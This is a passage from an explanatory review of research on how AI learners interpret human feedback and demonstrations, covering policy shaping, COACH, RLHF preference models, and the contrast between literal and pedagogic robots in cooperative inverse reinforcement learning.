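| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher. They could recognize several good strategies, while the simulated teacher had only one way to win and criticized every departure from it.

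Telling people that silence meant "good" made their feedback less useful. The instructions also told them to press the "correct" key only when they were sure an action was the best one, so they probably expressed much of their approval through silence. A learner that ignores silence would miss that approval. But both groups received the new instructions after judging the same videos once, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the scores.

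Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the learner interpreted silence. The learner did better when it took silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". People may tend to keep quiet when they are satisfied. But the videos showed fairly skilful play, so the learner could also have benefited simply from assuming that any action in them was good. When the researchers replaced the feedback with approval of every action, the learner did better than when they replaced it with criticism of every action. They acknowledge that they would need videos with different proportions of good and bad play to settle the matter.

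The best interpretation of silence probably also depends on the teacher. If someone stays silent after 60 per cent of good actions and 10 per cent of bad ones, silence multiplies by six the odds that an action was good. If a teacher praises readily but hates to criticize, silence suggests that the action was bad. Loftin and colleagues' SABL algorithm, which also treats feedback as evidence, can learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or criticism.

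Policy shaping assumes that a teacher judges each action against a fixed idea of what is right, and that the errors in those judgements are independent. But someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again. If a teacher approves of the same wrong action five times, the formula gives that action a 99 per cent chance of being right. Policy shaping also overestimates the chance that a poor action is right when a teacher praises it for being better than what the learner did before.

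### Praise for improvement

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give that kind of praise. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles. At first, some people saw the dog walk straight across the green tiles, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. On its third and final walk, the dog took the same safe but roundabout route for everyone.

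People responded to the first step of the dog's last walk on a scale from −50 to 50. Their average response was +9.8 if the dog's earlier walks had been bad, −18.3 if they had been as roundabout as the last one, and −10.8 if they had been good. So on average, people who saw the step as progress praised it, while the others punished the same step.

To describe this, MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation:

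advantage of a in s = Q(s, a) − Σ π(b | s) Q(s, b)

Here π(b | s) is the probability that the learner takes action b, and the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the alternative 0. If the learner picks each action half the time, the right action has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When the learner picks the right action three-quarters of the time, its advantage is 0.25, and once the learner always picks it, the advantage is 0. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage will therefore gradually stop praising a learner as it learns the right action.

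The same formula explains why a teacher might praise an action and later punish it. If a third action is worth 0.5, it has an advantage of +0.5 for a learner that always takes the worst action and −0.5 for one that always takes the best.

The dog experiment shows that people reward improvement, but not that their feedback matches the advantage in general. A dog that took its usual route did no better or worse than before, so its advantage should have been about zero, yet people punished it at least as heavily as the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that had ignored their feedback on two earlier walks.

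MacGlashan and colleagues built a learner for such teachers, called COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"). In its simplest form, it keeps a score for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^score. After it takes action a and receives feedback f, it changes that action's score by

α × f × (1 − probability of a)

Here α is the learning rate. COACH moves the other actions' scores in the opposite direction. Praise, however faint, always makes an action more likely, and silence changes nothing. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, the learner's behaviour improves on average until no small change would improve it further.

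A learner that treats praise as a fixed reward misreads a decline in praise. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 2.5 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. The robot correctly stays still, and the trainer gives it only 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls halfway towards 1, to 1.75. This is below the 2 predicted for moving forward, so the robot moves next time. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot. It had learned from many quick rewards to stay when it saw a ball, but a single reward for staying then made it leave.

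They also compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in a simulated grid, running each combination of learner and teacher 99 times.

| What the simulated teacher rewards | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal, with penalties for forbidden tiles | learned | sometimes failed | did badly unless feedback also affected earlier actions |
| Each correct step | got caught in loops | learned, slightly faster than COACH | learned |
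| Improvement on current behaviour | slow, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | learned best |

Each learner did best with the kind of teacher it was designed for, but COACH handled a change of teacher best. The formula given for TAMER in this experiment adds up feedback, whereas the original system predicts it, which makes the comparison with TAMER less clear. A learner that adds up feedback would not abandon an action because of weak praise, so this version's failures must have other causes.

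On the real robot, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned the three simplest. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH handles well.

COACH assumes that the teacher knows how the learner currently behaves. Teachers can only estimate this by watching, and they may stop praising a step too soon if they think the learner has already mastered it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) also found that the algorithm itself could settle on poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including feedback equal to the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

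Other researchers extended the two systems to harder tasks. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) adapted TAMER to situations that take many numbers to describe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. Both extensions let the systems take in more information but kept the original assumptions about what feedback means.

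### Judging rewards or decisions

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, people compare two examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, instead of rating one. A program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices, and the system then learns to earn that reward. To find the reward function, the program needs an assumption about how people choose.

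The usual assumption is that they prefer the example that collects more reward, known as the partial return:

P(prefer 1 over 2) = 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two examples. If people instead judge the quality of the decisions, the negative of each example's regret replaces R₁ and R₂. An example's regret is how much reward its decisions lose compared with the best possible ones.

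Suppose a delivery car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. In one clip, the car drives away from the destination for two moves and picks up the only coin. In another, it drives towards the destination for two moves.

| | Away, with the coin | Towards the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 + 1 = −1 | −2 |
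| Best possible reward afterwards | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Total | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Someone who judges by the reward in the clip prefers the coin with probability 0.73, while someone who judges by regret prefers the direct route with probability 0.95. If people judge by regret but the program is built on the assumption that they judge by reward, it may learn to treat driving towards the destination as valuable in itself.

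*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret explained people's choices better than partial return and led to more useful reward functions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the regret of a decision is the negative of its advantage, measured against the best possible behaviour. So people who compare clips seem to judge decisions, as COACH's teachers do, but against an ideal that stays the same. COACH's teachers compare an action with what the learner usually does, which changes as the learner improves.

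For a language model that gives a single reply, the distinction between reward and regret mostly disappears. The two replies being compared start from the same prompt, so the best possible result is the same for both. If training treats each reply as a complete action with nothing after it, the reply with the higher reward also has the lower regret. The two assumptions can again lead to different rankings when people judge part of a long conversation or a task with many steps, because a system may have made good progress that has not yet earned any reward.

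### Changing people's answers to fit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the assumption the algorithm already uses, rather than look for a better assumption. To know what participants were supposed to care about, the researchers taught them the point values in a delivery game like the one above. Then they tried three ways of changing how people compared routes.

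The first was to display each route's partial return or regret. Participants did not have to use the number, but their answers moved towards it. This is only a test of principle, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function and would not need to ask anyone.

The second was to train people to calculate one of the two numbers themselves, then have them judge routes in either the same game or a different one. The third was to change the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to think about partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and for regret they asked which one "reflects better decision-making".

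| Method | Target | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | yes | yes |
| | Regret | yes | yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | yes | no, it got worse |
| | Regret | yes | yes |
| Training, different game | Partial return | yes | yes |
| | Regret | no | yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | yes, slightly | yes |
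| | Regret | not reliably | yes |

People trained to judge by partial return in the same game did so, but the program learned worse from their answers. This result is an exception to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' conclusion that all the training led to better reward functions. The researchers attribute the worse learning to the fact that, under partial return, several reward functions can explain the same choices equally well. For example, adding 1 point to every move doesn't change how people compare two unfinished routes of equal length, but it can make driving around forever earn more points than arriving.

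The opposite happened with regret in a different game. The learned reward function improved even though people's answers had not moved towards regret, so the improvement must have come from something else or from chance. The researchers judged the reward functions by comparing performance curves by eye. They suspect people's answers didn't shift because learning to calculate regret and then a new game tired them out. There may also have been little room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return.

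Apart from the displays, each condition had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compared individual answers, and each person gave dozens, so the results are less certain than the small p-values suggest.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a last experiment, the game included tunnels that sent the car to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points collected and where the car ended up. Instead, their answers moved reliably towards regret, which ignores luck. The question about decision-making, meant to encourage regret, had no reliable effect.

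Outside the laboratory, people who compare a system's outputs may also be trying to teach it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgements to give it the norms they thought it should have. They also cite D'Alonzo and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that choosing a model of people's preferences is a form of survey design. In the delivery game, the researchers could check answers against point values they had taught. Designers have no such values for real raters, so if changing the question changes the answers, they cannot easily tell whether people are now expressing the same values more clearly or have started to judge something else.

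## Should an AI learner assume it is being taught?

A robot that watches someone work can interpret their actions in two ways. A literal robot assumes the person is just doing the task. A pedagogic robot assumes they are also choosing actions to inform it, so it learns from what they avoid as well as what they do. But if the person wasn't trying to teach, a pedagogic robot will mistake ordinary choices for deliberate hints.

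### A goal that only the human knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning from a person as a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do the task as efficiently as they can, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. In their game, the human has a reason to teach even if nobody asks her to, because a better-informed robot earns her more reward.

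In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
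| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A human who was just doing the task would make two staples. From this, a literal robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

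The robot benefits from her teaching even though it assumes she isn't teaching. If it accounted for her teaching, its estimates of θ would change slightly, but it would still make the same items.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated human steered a robot around a map, and then the robot took over. When the human just did the task, she went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. When she planned for what the robot would infer, she also visited other good places, and a literal robot (one that assumes the human is just doing the task) learned the rewards better.

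Finding the best strategies for both players requires assuming that they can agree in advance how each will act. But designers can program only the robot, so they have to guess what people will do.

### The case for a pedagogic robot

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) based their assumption about how a person will act on Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching. Their simulated human tends to choose actions that lead to good results for the team, taking into account what the robot will learn from them, but she sometimes makes mistakes. Their "pragmatic" robot interprets her actions by assuming that she chooses them this way.

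In their example, the human wants to make soup, but the robot starts by believing that she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits. A pedagogic robot works out that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, and concludes that she wants soup. A literal robot assumes that she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it never discovers its mistake.

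Fisac and colleagues also simulated games with four possible recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one. The number β sets how reliably the human chooses the best action.

| Human's reliability | Both literal | Both pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but every human in the table is simulated and behaves exactly as its robot expects. The comparison also changes the human and the robot together, so it doesn't show how much the pair would have gained if only the human had started teaching, or how much it would have lost if the robot had expected teaching and got none.

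As in Shafto and colleagues' model, the equations can have several solutions, so the two players also need to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues note that a pair could use a red button to ask for the blue object, as long as both followed that convention, though people usually settle on the obvious one.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a much faster way to solve such games. In the larger games this made solvable, the simulated human still taught, and the robot still did better by expecting to be taught.

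### When the robot misjudges the human

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it does more harm to take a teacher literally or to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, so a literal human walks on the grass half the time, while a pedagogic human always does, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both humans take the pavement.

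Suppose the robot thinks both rules equally likely and then sees the human take the pavement. By Bayes' rule, a literal robot gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

A pedagogic robot gives it

(0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0

Both robots' best guess is that grass is forbidden, and they differ only in how confident they are. Confidence matters if the robot can ask questions, because a robot that gives grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed may find it worth asking, while one that gives it no chance has no reason to. It also matters if more evidence arrives later, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0.

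One way to measure the cost of overconfidence is to take the robot's probability that grass is allowed, subtract the truth (1 if it is allowed, 0 if it isn't), and square the difference. Averaged over the two rules, the errors are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.06 | 0 |
| Literal human | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a human who teaches and worst with one who doesn't.

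Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff. H₀ is the literal human and R₀ is the best robot for her. H₁ is a human who teaches R₀, and R₁ is the best robot for H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best robot for H₁

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does

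U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best robot for H₀

The proof holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as the literal robot does at least as well with her teaching as it would if she weren't teaching. It also assumes that each robot responds optimally to the kind of human it assumes it has, and that real people behave like one of those two kinds.

Under this ranking, the literal robot has the better worst case. Its payoff never falls below U(H₀, R₀), while the pedagogic robot's can fall to U(H₀, R₁). Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach and how much each mistake lowers the payoff. The two mismatched pairs also contain different humans, so part of the literal robot's advantage in that comparison comes from having a partner who teaches.

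### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested whether the ranking holds for real behaviour on the coloured-tile routes from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, who had recruited 60 people, some to do the task and others to show it to a learner. Each robot watched a route and guessed which of the eight possible reward functions was the true one.

As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot guessed correctly significantly less often with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly so, while the theory predicts that it would do better. The pedagogic robot had an advantage in this comparison, because Ho and colleagues had chosen the settings of its model of teaching to match these same people.

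When Milli and Dragan replaced the human teachers with simulated ones that followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. So the human teachers must have departed from the model in a way that lowered the pedagogic robot's performance more than the literal robot's.

Milli and Dragan hypothesise that some people who are trying to teach still act literally, at least part of the time. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who were teaching. In a simulation where 70 per cent of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

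They also simulated people who switch between the two models from one step to the next. When every simulated person followed the pedagogic model on half of their steps, the proportion that best fitted the group as a whole, the pedagogic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90 per cent when each simulated person instead used the proportion that best fitted a particular participant, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than the switching did.

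But this explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways they haven't identified. The participants were told that another person would see the route, so one possibility is that they relied on that person to understand things a robot would miss.

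### Why a better model of people can mislead a robot

When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, its guesses did not improve. They used the mixture of literal and pedagogic steps, which predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone.

The paper shows how this can happen with a small numerical example, which can also be told about the lawn. Suppose there are nine demonstrations and three possible routes. Two models predict the same behavior when people are allowed to walk on the grass, but different behavior when it is forbidden.

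| Route | Times taken, grass allowed | Times taken, grass forbidden | Model A, if forbidden | Model B, if forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Along the edge | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The long way round | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the behaviour exactly, and the nine demonstrations are four times as likely under it as under Model B. But the robot needs to infer the rule, and only the edge route leaves that in doubt. When grass is allowed, both models give the edge route a probability of 1/3. A robot that starts with even odds and sees someone take that route therefore gives "forbidden" a probability of 1/2 under Model A and 2/3 under Model B. In the demonstrations, grass was forbidden two out of the three times that people took the edge route, so the model that predicts people worse leads to the better conclusion. (Milli and Dragan's printed calculation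 for Model B has one factor of 2/3 too many, but correcting it supports their claim.)

Model B does better in this example because its mistake cancels out a mistake in the robot's starting odds. The robot starts with even odds, but grass was forbidden in six of the nine cases. If it had started with a probability of 2/3 for "forbidden", Model A would have given the right answer and Model B would have overshot to 4/5. A model can also predict people better overall by getting irrelevant details right, such as which side of the pavement they prefer, while getting worse at predicting the detail that reveals the rule.

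Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about improving the model. They do show that an arbitrarily small error in a robot's model of people can lead to a very large error about what people want. But to produce this result, they had to imagine a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happens to see. Under milder conditions, they prove that

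expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c measures how sharply a person's actions single out one reward. The main condition is roughly that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that took them for expert pilots would misjudge where they were trying to land. The robot's estimates of the landing site improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from an expert pilot towards a program that imitated them.

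This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the actual error can rise while the bound falls. The imitation program also pooled data from all ten people, so the experiment could not show the harm caused by differences between them.

For a robot learning from people, knowing what kind of mistakes they make sometimes matters more than how few they make. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further off. A robot that assumed they could see both concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good. Wrong assumptions like this harmed the robot's learning much more than irrational behaviour did when the robot understood it.

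### A literal robot that ignores correction

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan that a literal robot can leave people unable to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order, and the low shape needs both at the side. The human places the next block and the robot places the last.

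Suppose the robot starts out giving the low shape a probability of 1/4, and the human wants the low shape. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone building the low shape would always do this and someone building the tall one would do it half the time, so it raises the probability to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

That is still below a half, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape. Nothing she can do with her one block will get her the low shape, however rational the robot thinks she is.

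A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wants the tall shape will start with the top block, because that makes her goal obvious. If she starts with a block at the side instead, the robot concludes that she wants the low shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategies in any game where each goal has its own signal and sending the signal carries no penalty.

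Their example follows Milli and Dragan's ranking, but it also shows why the ranking does not settle which robot to build. Suppose people really do want the low shape a quarter of the time. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human who teaches | 75% | 100% |
| Human just doing the task | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape. The pedagogic robot fails when a human who wants the tall shape starts at the side without meaning it as a signal. The pedagogic robot's worst case is worse, but it does better on average if more than a third of people teach.

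Lazarski and Fisac's main argument is about control and doesn't depend on that proportion. With a pedagogic robot, people always have a way to get what they want, even if not everyone uses it. But they have to know the signal, and in the model they have only a weak reason to use it. If the human imagined a literal robot that never made mistakes, both of her moves would lead to the tall shape, and she would have no reason to prefer either. In a longer task, she could also correct a literal robot by removing its block. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in calculations with simulated humans.

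### Learners that gain by expecting a teacher

There is some evidence from live teaching that a pedagogic assumption can help. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, studied a learner that improves its estimate a little after each example. At every step, the teacher sees a small batch of examples and picks the one that should help most. A naive learner adjusts its estimate to fit the chosen example. A teacher-aware learner also considers the examples that the teacher passed over:

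total adjustment = a + k × (a − b)

Here a is the adjustment the chosen example calls for, b is the average adjustment the whole batch calls for (weighted by how likely the learner thought the teacher was to choose each example), and k is how much weight the learner gives to the teacher's choice. If a is 0.3, b is 0.1 and k is 1, the learner moves by 0.5 instead of 0.3. Yuan and colleagues prove that a teacher-aware learner can make at least as much progress as a naive one on each step, provided that the chosen example pulls it closer to the target than the runner-up would.

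With machine teachers, the teacher-aware learner was much faster at tasks that included classifying images and simplifying equations. It beat the naive learner even when it saw only one of the rejected examples. Some of this speed may come from bigger steps. With the settings Yuan and colleagues report, k is around 20, while the naive learner had the same basic learning rate without this boost.

They then asked people to teach the values of the tiles on a small map. At each step, a participant saw what the learner believed and chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. Everyone taught both learners. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on all five maps, though it gained less from people than from machine teachers. It had no advantage with a teacher that picked arrows at random, because it treated random choices as deliberate. This result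 makes it less likely that bigger steps alone explain its success with people.

### Finding out what kind of teacher one has

A learner could also look for signs of teaching before assuming that it is being taught. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), a simulated tutor demonstrates goals with coloured balls, most of them purple. If the tutor picks purple less often than expected five times in a row, the learner concludes that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and that purple balls don't matter for the goal. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that artificial learners identify goals better when the teacher chooses clear demonstrations and the learner takes that choice into account. Neither result shows whether a learner could detect teaching by people, who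 are less consistent than simulated tutors.

Another approach is to learn from data how people behave, without deciding in advance whether they are teaching. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward directly instead of assuming a fixed model of the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a Minecraft player build a house whose plan it could not see. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies of such games had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

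Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player to train the assistant. Programs designed only to build as well as possible were poor at predicting what real players did, and they built much too fast. Programs that imitated recordings of five people predicted real players best but built too slowly, probably because their small errors added up. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a program that combined imitation with planning. It predicted people slightly less well than the best imitator, but it built at about the right speed and produced better assistants. This fits Milli and Dragan's warning that the model that predicts people best may not be the best one to learn with.

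Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. If the assistant built walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It learned to treat a small correction as a sign of what the player wanted elsewhere, although nobody had given it a formula for teaching. The study doesn't show how much of the assistant's success came from this, because the two assistants differed in their whole training method.

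A robot that is unsure what a lesson meant can also ask the teacher. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that works out which features of a task its teacher covered well and which they left unclear. It then asks the teacher to choose between two ways of doing the task that differ on the unclear points. Because it asks, the robot doesn't have to decide whether the teacher left something out on purpose.

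Mirenzi and Admoni have the robot correct its teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it has learned. In their study, 101 people each took turns teaching the robot with a simulated ideal teacher, whose lessons they didn't see. In some conditions, the robot gave them either a general summary of its beliefs or a correction tailored to what that person probably had wrong. The robot ended up closest to the right answer with tailored corrections, but the simulated teacher contributed to that result. In the rounds that people taught, tailored corrections worked better than saying nothing but no better than the general summary. So the study supports telling teachers what the robot knows, but gives weaker support for modelling what each teacher believes.

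### A clever learner or a predictable one

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to help people teach than to build robots that read more into people's actions. A simple robot may learn more than a clever one if people can predict how it will interpret them. The human with the paperclips could teach a literal robot well because she knew what it would conclude from two staples. People were also best at training the short-sighted dogs, whose responses roughly followed the latest feedback.

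Even a literal robot can be hard to teach if it expects too much of people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to perfectly their robot expected the simulated human to act, and teaching worked best when it expected some mistakes. If the robot expects perfection, the human cannot show which goal she has in mind when many different goals lead to the same perfect route. At the other extreme, a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what people do.

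People also have to know that the robot is literal. Someone who expects it to infer more than their examples show may stop teaching too soon, although a second example or a question could still make their meaning clear. The opposite mismatch is harder to repair, because a pedagogic robot can become certain of something that nobody meant to tell it.

The experiments with people favour different learners, perhaps because the people were in different situations. Yuan and colleagues' participants only had to teach, and they could see what the learner believed. The people who crossed the coloured tiles were also earning points for themselves, and no learner was there to respond. A pedagogic robot is therefore a safer choice when someone is only choosing what to teach than when they are also pursuing a goal of their own. But Milli and Dragan tested their robots on recordings, so nobody could get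 used to either one. With practice, people might learn to be more explicit with a literal robot, or learn what a pedagogic robot infers from their actions and stop giving it signals they don't intend.
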